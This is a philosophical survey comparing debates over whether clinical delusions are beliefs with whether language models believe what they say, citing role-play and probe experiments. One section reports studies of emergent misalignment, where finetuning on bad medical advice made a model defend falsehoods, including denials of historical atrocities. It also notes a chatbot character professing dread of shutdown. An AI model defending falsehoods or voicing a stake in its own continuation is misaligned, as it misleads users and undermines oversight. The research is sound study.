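People who think they believe something also tend to come to believe it. If a woman is convinced that she believes her husband is an impostor, we would expect her to rely on the idea that he is one when she decides what to do, and relying on it is a large part of believing it. Currie accepts that she is likely to end up with the belief. So even if a delusion begins as an imagining, it may not remain one. Currie also needs to explain why patients mistake only one or a few of their imaginings for beliefs, when a fault in telling the two apart should affect many more.

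### Role play and what lies behind it

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar proposal about chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They argued that we understand a chatbot's behaviour best as role play, and that this lets us avoid ascribing human mental states to the model. For example, when a chatbot says it dreads being switched off, we can say it is playing a character who dreads this. We can then no more infer the model's own fears from the character's words than we can infer an actor's fears from his lines.

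The comparison with Currie's patient is imperfect, because the patient has thousands of real beliefs as well as the imagined one. Currie's theory of imagination seems to require those real beliefs. He holds that imagining re-creates belief without its usual causes or its usual connection to action, and a creature that had never believed anything would have nothing to re-create. If a model has no beliefs, then it can't imagine in Currie's sense, and its "role play" is just the production of text that suits a character. For role play to be more than that, the model must have some beliefs of its own, separate from the character's, as an actor playing Macbeth knows that he hasn't killed anyone.

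An actor also knows that he is acting, whereas Currie's patient does not know that she is imagining. A model that played Darwin on request would therefore be more like the actor. It would resemble the patient only if it mistook Darwin's opinions for its own.

Even when nobody has asked a model to play a role, we can't find out what, if anything, it believes outside a role just by asking it. Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that models constantly select whichever persona best fits the context. If the usual helpful assistant is one of these personas, its answers are also part of a role. Researchers therefore need evidence from inside the model as well as from what it says.

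### An experiment with historical characters

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such evidence by having models play people who held beliefs now known to be false. The 15 characters were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they generated 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed"), such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the character would have rejected too ("era-false"). If playing Darwin makes a model treat all falsehoods as a little more credible, its treatment of both sets should change equally. If it makes the model adopt Darwin's view of the world, its treatment of the era-believed statements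 should change more.

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated the central tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, described the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and knowledge.
- In-context learning gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
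- Ordinary finetuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice.
- Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a written account of the character's worldview over its own out-of-character answers. It then trained the model on self-descriptions written as the character.

For comparison, they also studied models with emergent misalignment. The term comes from a case in which finetuning on insecure code made a model hostile on unrelated topics. In this study, the training examples were mostly bad medical advice.

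To see what the models represented as true, Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe, which they trained on the model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements. They rescaled the probe's raw score *s* for each statement as

(*s* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*),

where *F* is the average score of false statements and *T* the average score of true ones. A typical falsehood therefore scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1.

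They also ran two behavioural tests. In both, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as though the model had just made it. In one test they then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and in the other they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. A second language model judged whether the first model stood by the claim or reasoned from it.

The models took on the characters readily. With a system prompt, Llama gave the character's identity every time that the researchers asked, and with ordinary finetuning it did so 98% of the time. The 32 biographical facts worked only about half the time. But the lighter methods barely changed what the probe found, as the results for the three kinds of finetuning on Llama show:

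| Training | Shift in probe score towards "true" | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

These figures measure somewhat different things. The Open Character Training range is how much further era-believed statements moved than era-false ones, and the value depends on the network layer examined. The emergent misalignment figure covers only statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, which moved the most, while the percentages beside it cover 13 topics.

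Era-believed statements scored 0.43 on average after ordinary finetuning, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before the model played anyone. The model therefore never represented the aether as quite as false as a typical falsehood, perhaps because the probe responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds.

The behavioural results help with this problem. After ordinary finetuning, the model stood by 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, 14% of the era-believed falsehoods and 0.5% of the era-false ones. The character's opinions made some difference, but the model gave up most of the false ones when questioned. It often stayed in role as it did so, still speaking as Darwin, for instance, while conceding the point. The same characters defended true claims much more often, which suggests that the model was not merely playing a modest Darwin.

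For the lighter methods, this is reasonable evidence that a model keeps a representation of present-day facts while playing the role. It resembles Currie's account of imagining, since the background view remains available and affects what the model does when pressed. Open Character Training changed the models more. It also raised by 37.5 percentage points the rate at which Llama denied modern facts that the character could not have accepted. The effects on Qwen were weaker.

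Emergent misalignment went deeper than role play even with the same number of training examples. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of either bad medical advice or conversation in the character of Ada Lovelace. The model trained on the advice stood by 46% of its false claims, while the one playing Lovelace stood by 3%. They suggest that finetuning on a character selects a role that the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes its view of the world.

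Some of the evidence is less clear than it looks in the table. Open Character Training and emergent misalignment changed how the activations encoded truth, so the researchers trained new probes for those models. For Open Character Training on Llama, the shift was 0.20 with the new probe but 0.04 with the original. They attribute this difference mainly to scale, since the shift was large again when they kept the original probe's direction but recalculated its averages. Also on Llama, biographical facts from other characters' lives had about three quarters of the effect of facts from the right character's life, so part of the effect came simply from reading about somebody's past. The researchers also ran each conversation only once.

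Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile unless researchers ground them in what the model does. Sturgeon and colleagues partly did this by comparing each statement's probe score with whether the model stood by the statement. After ordinary finetuning, the model stood by about 7% of statements with a fairly low probe score and 27% of those with a fairly high one. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

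The experiment cannot show whether the view behind the role is a belief, because it compares a model playing Darwin with the same model in its ordinary state, which may itself be a role. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure. But the results are evidence against the idea that a model has nothing behind its characters except a readiness to produce whatever text fits the context. That idea does not easily explain why a model that was fluent as Darwin so often abandoned Darwin's mistakes but kept what he got right.

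### Between imagining and believing

Egan calls his proposed state "bimagining". The usual effects of a belief do not always occur together, and a state might have some of them along with some of the effects of imagining. A patient who bimagines that his wife is an impostor might assert it with complete conviction and refuse to kiss her, yet never look for his real wife. Bimagining explains such inconsistent behavior better than pure belief or pure imagining does.

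Egan's account fits so well because he designed it to. Noordhof objects that we don't know how bimaginings affect emotions, or when they interact with beliefs, except by looking at the patients whose behaviour they are supposed to explain. He also mentions the philosopher Amy Kind's example of a woman whose partner has just died. She hears a noise in the next room and for a moment thinks it is him. She believes he is dead, but the belief hasn't sunk in yet. A belief can therefore have patchy effects without being a different kind of state.

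Open Character Training may produce something like a bimagining in a model. After this training, Llama defended its character's false beliefs about as firmly as the misaligned models defended theirs, but the probe measured only a partial change. Chalmers distinguishes a model that merely plays a role from one that has realised it, and this model seems to fall between the two. Noordhof's objection applies here too, because we cannot predict what the model will do next just by calling its state a mixture. Researchers can answer this objection more easily than clinicians can, because they can ask the same model many more questions and see which effects occur together.

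Stephens and Graham care less about whether the underlying state is a belief. In their view, it might be an imagining, a hunch or a foreboding. A person has a delusion when they identify with this thought as their own, cling to it despite strong considerations against it, and lack insight into what it is and how it harms them. This account explains why people keep delusions that ruin their work and friendships, and why the states behind delusions seem so varied.

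Noordhof replies that clinging to a thought makes most sense if the person takes it to be true. Suppose a woman has the thought that worms are eating her bones, is very distressed by it, and keeps telling people about it even though this harms her reputation. Her behavior and distress are easy to understand if she believes the thought, but the reason for them is unclear if she only imagines it. On Stephens and Graham's account, the person's attitude to the thought needs explaining rather than the thought itself, and belief is still the simplest explanation of that attitude.

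The misaligned models' persistence in their claims was also partly independent of the probe's scores. They often stood by false statements even on neutral factual topics such as geography, where the training had hardly changed those scores. Llama stood by 56% of false statements but only 35% of true ones, so this was not just a general refusal to back down. But for Stephens and Graham, a person must also recognise the thought as their own and fail to see how it harms them. In these tests the researchers had written the claim for the model, and it is not obvious that a false claim about geography harms a model.

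### Accepting a premise

A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial. She uses this as a premise in court whether or not she believes it, and she needn't use it at home. Frankish thinks some delusions may be like this. He distinguishes two levels of the mind. At the lower level, people have desires and degrees of confidence, which show in what they are disposed to do. At the upper level, they commit themselves to policies of using certain claims as premises in conscious reasoning. A belief at this level is an unrestricted policy of this kind, whereas the lawyer's policy is restricted to the trial.

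On this account, a man with Capgras delusion has a policy of reasoning from the premise that an impostor has replaced his wife. He also wants to go on living in his home and to stay on good terms with his family, so he doesn't apply the policy when it would interfere with either goal. This explains why he argues for the delusion but does little about it. It also explains why evidence has so little effect, because people can adopt premises for reasons unrelated to their truth. Doxasticists describe delusions as beliefs that fall short of the standards of rationality, but if Frankish is right, those standards may not apply to delusions.

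It is hard to say why anyone would adopt such a policy. A paralysed patient who denies her paralysis may want to be well, which would give her a motive, but it is much harder to find a motive for accepting that one is dead. Frankish's account also makes some actions harder to understand. If the man calls the police, we would ordinarily say he does so because he thinks an impostor is in his house. On Frankish's account, he calls them because he is confident, usually unconsciously, that reasoning from this premise will lead him to do something desirable.

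Dub tries to supply the missing motive. He thinks a feeling of unfamiliarity leads the man to accept that the woman is an impostor, and that the man experiences this feeling as a kind of inner evidence. Feelings like this let us respond quickly to an alarm without revising everything else we believe. Dub gives a similar account of phobias, in which someone who fears spiders may treat a harmless spider as dangerous without believing that it is.

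Noordhof replies that phobias have large effects on behaviour, so the comparison with them weakens one of the main reasons for denying that delusions are beliefs. A feeling of unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why the man says "she is an impostor" rather than "she is my wife, but she feels like a stranger". The obvious explanation is that the feeling makes him take it to be true that she is an impostor. But Noordhof thinks Dub's idea could fit a patient who cannot get rid of a delusion but doesn't take it to be true, because he sees that everything else he trusts contradicts it.

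Language models often reason from premises supplied by users. If a user asks a model to plan a household budget on the assumption that interest rates will halve next year, the model will work out the effect on the mortgage. In another conversation, the same model's answer might be that rates are unlikely to halve. Acceptance is a natural name for this way of using a premise, and it explains why changing the prompt so easily changes what a model seems to think.

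But restriction to a context doesn't separate acceptance from belief in models the way it does in people. The lawyer could keep relying on her premise at home but chooses not to. A model without a separate memory loses everything in the prompt when the conversation ends, including the user's real name and the assumption about interest rates. A more informative test is whether the model stops relying on the premise within the conversation when the purpose no longer calls for it, such as when the user asks halfway through whether she should sign a real mortgage contract that afternoon.

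Frankish's acceptances also rest on desires, since people adopt premises because they want something. Instruction-following models have a trained tendency to go along with what users say, but philosophers dispute whether this amounts to wanting to please them. A model also does not always fully accept the claims its role requires. The lawyer would reason from her client's innocence throughout the trial, whereas Llama, after ordinary finetuning, reasoned from its character's false claims only about a third of the time, even though it was still supposed to be that character.

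### Empty speech

Berrios's view is the most radical. He argues that delusions cannot be beliefs because patients don't regard them as the most probable explanation of their strange experiences. He calls them "empty speech acts", utterances that resemble assertions but don't mean anything. If Berrios is right, delusions have no content for patients to act on or reconcile with their other beliefs, so their failure to do so needs no explanation.

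Noordhof replies that patients with monothematic delusions plainly understand the words they use. A man who says that his wife is an impostor uses "wife" and "impostor" correctly when talking about other subjects, and understands them when other people do. Patients also draw conclusions from their delusions, as LU did when she suggested that the flu might have killed her. People do not look for the cause of an event they have mentioned only in meaningless words.

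The closest equivalent to Berrios's view in the debate about models is Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that the outputs of language models are meaningless. But Berrios's patient is an ordinary speaker whose words are empty on one topic, so we can answer Berrios by pointing to how well the patient speaks on others. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's words are meaningless on every topic, and pointing to its fluency on other topics would assume what they deny.

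One can also accept that outputs have meaning but deny that they express any attitude. A recorded announcement that the train is late has meaning because a person recorded it, although the loudspeaker believes nothing about the train. A model's words might likewise get their meaning from the people who wrote its training data. This is less plausible when a model invents a new name for something it has just made up. No earlier writer used the name for that thing, so the connection between the two can't have come from the training data.

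The experiment with historical characters bears on the claim that outputs express no attitude, because what the model would defend depended partly on what it represented as true, whereas a loudspeaker represents nothing as true. But this doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that meaning requires certain intentions. A model could accurately represent the date of the Battle of Waterloo without intending anything by the words it produces about that date.

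In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. Leighton thinks the answer depends on which theoretical framework we use to describe speech, and that models respond to the norms of language without owning them. This extends the dispute from what a model intends by a particular sentence to whether norms apply to it at all.

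### The argument from norms of belief

Many philosophers think that belief has a built-in standard of correctness. If someone believes that it is raining and it isn't, something has gone wrong with the belief, whereas nothing has gone wrong if she only imagines rain. The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman uses this idea to argue that language models may be incapable of having beliefs. She distinguishes three views. Some philosophers deny that there are any norms of belief. Those she calls "mere constitutivists" think that there is a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, as part of what we mean by "belief". Normativists think that the norm has real authority over believers. She argues that if either of the last two views is right, the structure of language models rules out their having beliefs or intentions.

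The argument does not depend on how often models make mistakes, unlike most arguments about delusions. Breaking a norm is different from not being subject to it. A footballer who picks up the ball commits a foul, but a dog that runs onto the pitch and picks it up does not. Because LA-O is subject to the norm and violates it, we can say that she is wrong to think that her hand belongs to someone else. A normativist could therefore accept that delusions are very bad beliefs and still hold that even a model's most accurate answers are not beliefs. This blocks the parity argument that Cappelen and Dever make for models, because showing that people violate the norms too does not show that models are subject to them.

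One reply is to reject the norm. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, maintains that belief has no special kind of norm. He thinks there are good reasons to try to believe the truth, but that they come from moral, personal or possibly aesthetic values, as reasons for doing other things do. If so, we can criticise people for what they believe without supposing that belief has a standard of its own, and Hernandez Flowerman's argument fails at its first step.

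Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* also starts from norms but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. On this approach, we ascribe to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its purposes, information and capabilities. Wilder makes this precise with a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. If an agent's preferences are coherent enough, it must act as if it assigned probabilities to possible states of the world and chose whatever had the highest expected value. We can call those probabilities its beliefs.

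Wilder and Hernandez Flowerman use norms for different purposes. In Wilder's account, an interpreter uses them to work out what a system believes, and the system need not recognise them. Hernandez Flowerman's argument requires the norms to apply to the system itself. Savage's theorem does not settle whether they apply, since a chess program can also choose its moves as if it were maximising an expected value.

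The argument depends on what makes a system subject to a norm. Developers correct models for false answers, and models change as a result, but we also reset a slow clock without thinking that it has neglected a duty. Unlike the clock, a model can state the standard, apply it to its own earlier answer and withdraw that answer. Normativists who think this responsiveness is enough will find it hard to exclude models because of their structure. Those who think a believer must also own the norm, in the sense in which Leighton says models do not, can keep the argument. But they need an account of ownership on which LA-O still owns the norm when no evidence will persuade her that the hand is hers.

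## The view that there is sometimes no yes-or-no answer

Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer to whether LA-O believes that her hand belongs to someone else, whereas doxasticists and anti-doxasticists both expect one. In *Mad Belief?* (2012), he argues that many delusions have only some of the typical effects of belief, and that the most accurate description of such a case lists which effects are present and which are missing.

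### Partial matches

Schwitzgebel's argument begins with an imaginary woman, Daiyu, who supposedly believes that most pearls are white. She acquired this belief by watching a sunset, and its only effects are that she flushes on one side of her body when she is on the phone and picks seventeen when asked for a number between one and twenty. She says that most pearls are black, and she would never suggest pearls to a friend who wanted white jewellery. Schwitzgebel concludes that Daiyu does not believe that most pearls are white, because nothing in her has the effects that such a belief normally has.

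We can imagine a long series of people between Daiyu and an ordinary believer, each with slightly more of the usual effects of belief than the last. Belief is unlikely to begin at one exact point in the series, so some people in the middle neither clearly believe nor clearly fail to believe. Schwitzgebel compares "believes" to "tall". Whether we call a man of five foot eleven tall depends on the context, and just giving his height is often more helpful.

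This shows that in-between cases are possible, but not that delusions are among them. For that, Schwitzgebel relies on patients like the woman who says that her nurses want to poison her but happily eats the food they bring. He uses the case of Juliet to argue that sincere assertion is not enough for belief. Juliet says with complete confidence that all races are equally intelligent, but is surprised when a Black person says something clever. Dutta would presumably say that she has an explicit belief and a separate implicit one. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. We care about beliefs because they shape how people act and react in general, and Juliet's reactions don't match what she says.

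Being in between believing and not believing is different from being unsure. Someone who is 70% confident of rain will hedge in every situation. Porcher (2015), in *Can Dispositionalism About Belief Vindicate Doxasticism About Delusion?*, recounts Schwitzgebel's example of a churchgoer who is a convinced theist in some moods and finds religious doctrine absurd in others. No single percentage describes this man's confidence, because he doesn't hedge in either mood.

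### Delusions as explanations of action

Bortolotti objects that a sliding scale makes it hard to say whether a patient acted intentionally, which matters for ethics and policy. Schwitzgebel replies that it often is hard to say, and that a theory that makes it look easy would be misleading. He also points out that Bortolotti comes close to his view at the end of her book, where she writes that most patients endorse their delusions only "to some extent, and with limitations".

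According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bortolotti and, separately, Bayne and Hattiangadi have since raised a different objection, that delusions play the role of belief in explaining and predicting intentional action. The man who shot at his supposed second head is a clear example, and it is hard to see what we would gain by saying he was in between believing and not believing it was there.

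Behaviour that seems to conflict with a delusion may follow from it. The writer Esmé Weijun Wang has described how, during an episode of Cotard delusion, she woke her husband and, crying with joy, told him that they were both dead and that she had a second chance. She then carried on much as usual, except that she was kinder, even to telemarketers. She had concluded that she was in an afterlife, where it made sense to act out an improved version of normal life. An observer who didn't know this might have taken her ordinary behaviour as evidence that she didn't really believe she was dead.

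Schwitzgebel can agree that Wang believed she was dead, or very nearly did, since his view applies only to people whose dispositions are mixed. If the woman in the hospital believed her food was poisoned, we would expect her to refuse it, but she eats it. Perhaps she has another conviction that explains this, as Wang did, but someone would have to find it. The objection reduces the number of in-between cases but doesn't show that there are none.

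Most people would not describe these patients as in between believing and not believing. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri ran five studies in which people treated monothematic delusions as typical beliefs, and frequent assertion influenced them more than a consistent record of other behaviour. Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, reports these results but still thinks the everyday concept of belief is too vague to settle whether delusions are beliefs. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they will be quick to ascribe beliefs to them, because chatbots produce assertions more readily than other behaviour.

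### Porcher's two arguments

Bayne and Pacherie based their appeal to excusing conditions on Schwitzgebel's theory, but Porcher thinks the theory cannot support their doxasticism. He builds on Tumulty's *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief*, which distinguishes excusing a missing reaction from explaining it. A patient who keeps quiet for fear of being sent to hospital is still disposed to speak, so her fear excuses her silence. But a general lack of motivation may explain why a patient never looks for his missing wife without showing that he has any disposition to look for her.

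Bayne and Pacherie also appeal to context. Suppose a schoolgirl has memorised that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure what Pilgrims are. When predicting her score in a quiz on dates, her teacher can say that she believes it, but not when predicting what she will write in an essay. On Schwitzgebel's theory, "believes" is convenient shorthand for some of her dispositions, and there is no further fact about whether she *really* believes it. Doctors may use the same shorthand for a delusion, but this gives them only a reason to use the word, whereas doxasticists want to say that delusions are in fact beliefs.

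Tumulty (2012) applies similar reasoning to Bortolotti's comparison with everyday irrationality. If delusions resemble superstitions, perhaps neither are full beliefs.

In his 2018 chapter, Porcher goes further and argues that the debate is mostly about words. He uses Dub's test of whether the two sides can still disagree when neither may use the disputed term. A cook and a botanist who argue over whether a cucumber is a fruit have nothing left to argue about once each has explained what they mean by "fruit". Porcher suspects that the same is true of "belief". He also thinks that both sides generalise from selected cases. In one review of 260 cases of delusional misidentification, for instance, 18% involved physical violence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such delusions never lead to action.

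Porcher is not satisfied with "in-between" either. He says it is accurate enough for everyday purposes but does not explain what causes a delusion or describe what having one is like. He recommends that researchers stop asking whether delusions are beliefs and study the processes that produce them.

The debate seems only partly verbal. Two clinicians who have agreed never to say "belief" can still disagree about whether a patient would look for his wife if he were less depressed, and treating the depression could give them some evidence. Tumulty's distinction between a blocked disposition and an absent one is therefore about more than words, and any careful description of a patient has to account for it.

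### Superficialism and belief*

Schwitzgebel sets out his general position, which he calls "superficialism", in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, a paper he was writing in March 2025. The position, a consequence of his dispositionalism, is that internal mechanisms matter only because they support a person's dispositions to act, reason and feel. On this view, an alien that recoils from plaid dungarees, refuses to buy them and thinks less of people who wear them believes that they are hideous, however it works inside, while a creature built just like us but with none of these tendencies doesn't believe it.

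Schwitzgebel's main defence of this view is practical. When we wonder what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees, we want to know whether she would like a pair for her birthday or what she privately thinks of ours, not what her neurons are doing. Defenders of stored representations reply that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying machinery. Schwitzgebel answers that such an account would cover only human belief, or perhaps mammalian belief, when the question is whether something built quite differently could believe anything.

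For Schwitzgebel, believing that there is beer in the fridge consists partly in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, such as surprise at finding none. A system with no experiences could therefore be at most an in-between case of believing, however closely its behaviour matched a believer's. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a narrower dispositionalism that considers only behaviour and reasoning, and so implies that language agents can have beliefs.

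We may not know for a long time whether any AI system is conscious, so Schwitzgebel defines a substitute, belief*, that makes no commitment about consciousness. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets roughly these conditions:

- It consistently says so, or something equivalent, when someone asks.
- It often relies on this when the subject is relevant to something else it is writing.
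- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter.
- It goes on doing all this unless it receives new evidence to the contrary.

Chalmers's "quasi-belief" serves much the same purpose, but he defines it by whether we can interpret the system's behaviour as a believer's. Schwitzgebel expects people to eventually drop the asterisk and the word "belief" to change its meaning.

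He first proposed belief* in a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), which listed only the first four conditions. When he asked GPT-4 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it said iron and then, without explanation, technetium, but the correct answer is cobalt. He concluded that it had no stable answer. However, it firmly rejected his suggestion that Nice was the capital of France, so he thought it might have a belief* about Paris. He also presumed language models were not conscious.

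The later paper makes stability a separate condition and is more cautious about consciousness, because Schwitzgebel thinks the scientific consensus against conscious AI might soon break down. The models' mistakes had also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes answered the manganese question correctly, but in one reply it first said iron, then listed the elements in order and arrived at cobalt. Schwitzgebel still held that models of the time did not in general meet the conditions, but he was more willing to grant them beliefs* about common knowledge, such as the capital of France. He now thought the difficulty was telling where a model's beliefs* ended and its "wobbly responding" began.

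Both models are now old, so these mistakes are weak evidence about current ones. But the answer can still differ from topic to topic. A model may have a belief* about Paris and none about manganese, just as LA-O can have ordinary beliefs about the weather while her state of mind about her hand is in between believing and not believing.

### Whose dispositions?

Whether the stability condition is met can depend on whether we attribute dispositions to the model or to a single instance of it, meaning the model running in one conversation. Schwitzgebel reports that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. If the conflicting answers come from different conversations, they show that the model has no stable preference, but each instance might still have had one.

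Chalmers looks for an entity that does the processing, lasts through a conversation, forms a single system, and has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have. The model fits badly because it is abstract, never changes during a conversation, and behaves very differently from one conversation to the next. Hardware also fits badly, since conversations move between servers and each server handles many at once. An instance, which Chalmers calls a "virtual instance" because the processing can take place anywhere, fits much better. But some chatbots switch between models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the whole thread, which can include several virtual instances. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this account focuses on the mechanics and neglects what the interaction is like.

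Beckmann and Butlin argue against treating a whole thread as one mind, based on how models produce text. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to write a rhyming line to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words that followed. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the text so far but not the first model's activations, and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model moves to a new server, it can rebuild nearly identical activations from the text, so they think the instance can survive the move.

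This means that a belief based on something the user has typed will usually survive a change of model, because the next model can read the same text, but a belief that the first model had worked out and not yet written down may be lost.

Beckmann and Butlin also take characters seriously as candidates, if they are stable enough. They reserve the word "persona" for a coherent set of dispositions that a model tends to settle into, such as the helpful assistant's. Darwin, by contrast, is only a role, which a model can play without much underlying change. Some users report that a chatbot has gradually revealed itself to be conscious. Chalmers calls this character "Aura". Lu and colleagues produced a similar change by steering a conversation towards the model's own experience, and tracked the model's activations as they moved away from the region typical of the assistant.

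In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had become Aura and shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the assistant, leaving the text unchanged. The model had answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, but after the change it called itself a language model all ten times. This preliminary evidence from one model suggests that a persona has a physical basis beyond the text of the conversation.

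If personas are minds, each appearance of Aura in a conversation might be a separate mind, or all of one model's Auras might be a single mind that appears in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin leave both options open, along with the possibility that the mind is the virtual instance. They also acknowledge a problem with counting each appearance as a separate mind, because when Aura replaces the assistant, she has access to everything the assistant had been keeping track of. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, also kept his memories, and we usually say he was the same person afterwards.

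### One sentence, three verdicts

Suppose a user has chatted for an hour with a model speaking as a retired astronaut. The astronaut insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. A researcher then copies the conversation and continues each copy differently, much as Smolin and Wilder did to track changes in a model's degree of belief.

When the user asks the astronaut about the wall, every copy says it is visible, defends the claim and infers that a wide motorway would be visible too. When the user ends the game and asks for help with a school worksheet, almost every copy says the wall is not visible. When the user asks for a caption for a museum poster, half the copies repeat the astronaut's claim and half correct it. In new conversations without the astronaut, the same model nearly always says the wall is not visible.

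The *character* has the belief* that the wall is visible, if characters can have beliefs* at all. (Keeling and Street would allow this, but Beckmann and Butlin would probably class the astronaut as a role, not a persona.) The *model* has the belief* that the wall is not visible, because that is what it says and relies on across nearly all its conversations. The *instance* is in between, because it relies on the wall being visible in some tasks and not visible in others, and like the churchgoer it does not hedge in either. These verdicts are compatible because they concern different things, but "Does the AI believe it?" has no answer until we say whether we mean the character, the model or the instance.

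The worksheets support the objection that the instance knows the truth and is only playing a role. The captions count against it, because some were wrong even though the user had stopped the game before asking for them. If all the captions had been correct, role play would have been the better description, and we could simply have said that the instance did not believe the astronaut's claim.

### Is "in-between" an evasion?

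The description would be evasive if it stopped there. A complete report on the instance would give the exact claim, the kinds of request the researcher tried, how often the copies asserted the claim, denied it or relied on it in each, and what changed the results. For example, the researcher might ask for the captions again, with a reminder to check the facts. If every caption were then correct, inattention would be a plausible excuse for the earlier errors. If half were still wrong, the tendency to rely on the truth in writing captions would seem to be weak or missing. The report would also make clear whether the researcher was claiming anything about consciousness.

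A report like this is more useful than a simple verdict because it lets a reader predict that the worksheet will probably be right and that the caption may well be wrong. Someone told only that the instance believes the wall is visible will expect it to get the worksheet wrong, and someone told only that it doesn't will print the caption without checking it. Similarly, a nurse who knows that a patient talks about poison but eats her meals can expect the patient to make accusations at lunchtime but not to starve. If these predictions fail, the report needs correcting.

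Porcher would still want to know why the captions go wrong. With a model, researchers could investigate this directly by altering the stored activations from the astronaut's replies, as Beckmann and Butlin did with Aura's, and asking for the caption again. If the errors disappeared while the text of the conversation stayed the same, those activations would be part of the cause.

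## Does the state respond to evidence?

Anti-doxasticists often argue that beliefs respond to evidence and delusions don't, so delusions are not beliefs. Most doxasticists agree that delusions don't respond to evidence, but deny that beliefs must. Bortolotti rejects what she calls the background view, on which someone who departs too widely from the norms of rationality has no beliefs at all. Applied to evidence, this view implies that believers must respond rationally to counter-evidence most of the time. Bortolotti is surely right to reject that, because many ordinary beliefs survive plenty of evidence against them.

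### Must a belief respond to evidence?

In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, the philosopher Carolina Flores defends a weaker requirement. Anyone who believes something must have the capacity to revise that belief rationally when relevant evidence arrives, though they may seldom use it. She argues from the purpose of the concept of belief, which she thinks is in large part to pick out the attitudes we can hope to change by offering evidence. If a friend thinks the chemist shuts at six, we can try to change her mind by showing her the sign on the door. If she is only imagining that it shuts at six, for a story she is writing, the sign gives her no reason to imagine something else. Flores contrasts offering evidence with bullying and appeals to emotion, which may change what people think without supporting it.

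Belief has to require a capacity to respond to evidence, because the alternatives are too strict or too lax. Many ordinary beliefs would not qualify if a belief had to be easy for anyone to change. But if an attitude counted as a belief whenever evidence might change it by a fluke, knowing that it was a belief would not help us decide whether to argue against it.

Animals can meet the requirement. Bees seem to update a mental map of their surroundings when another bee's dance indicates where pollen is. Caterpillars climb trees by moving towards the light, so they climb down and starve if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree. Flores concludes that bees have attitudes that respond to evidence, whereas caterpillars follow a fixed routine. She also excludes attitudes governed only by association, because associations need repeated experience, while a single piece of evidence can be enough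 to change a belief.

Schwitzgebel suggested to Flores that the concept of belief might instead serve to explain and predict behaviour. She replies that desires help us do that too, so we would still need to say what is special about belief. This is fair, but it doesn't show that what is special is responding to evidence. If a man acted on a conviction, reasoned from it and sincerely asserted it, but no evidence could shift it, Flores would have to deny that he believes it. She is open to a milder version of her view, on which responding to evidence is typical of belief but not necessary, and that version is easier to defend.

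### Capacities and masks

In *Delusional Evidence-Responsiveness* (2021), Flores had already argued that delusions meet her requirement. She compares the capacity to respond to evidence with the capacity to run ten kilometres in under 40 minutes. Someone has the running capacity if they would do it when rested, uninjured and trying hard, even if they are usually tired. Similarly, a person has the capacity to respond to evidence if they would rationally revise their view on receiving it in suitable conditions. Those conditions exclude mental interference, such as exhaustion or a strong wish to be right. A mask is a factor that stops someone from exercising a capacity without removing it.

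A delusion can therefore be evidence-resistant, in that evidence rarely changes the patient's mind, and still be evidence-responsive, in that it could. If so, both of the usual arguments fail, because delusions don't refute the idea that belief requires a capacity to respond to evidence, and that idea doesn't rule out delusions as beliefs.

Flores describes three kinds of mask, one of which is unusual experience. A woman with Capgras delusion feels no warmth every time she looks at her husband, so she keeps getting what seems to be new evidence for her delusion. A stroke patient, HS, shows how hard such experiences are to overrule. He had come to accept that his left side was paralysed, but he still sometimes felt that he could get up and walk, and had to tell himself that he couldn't.

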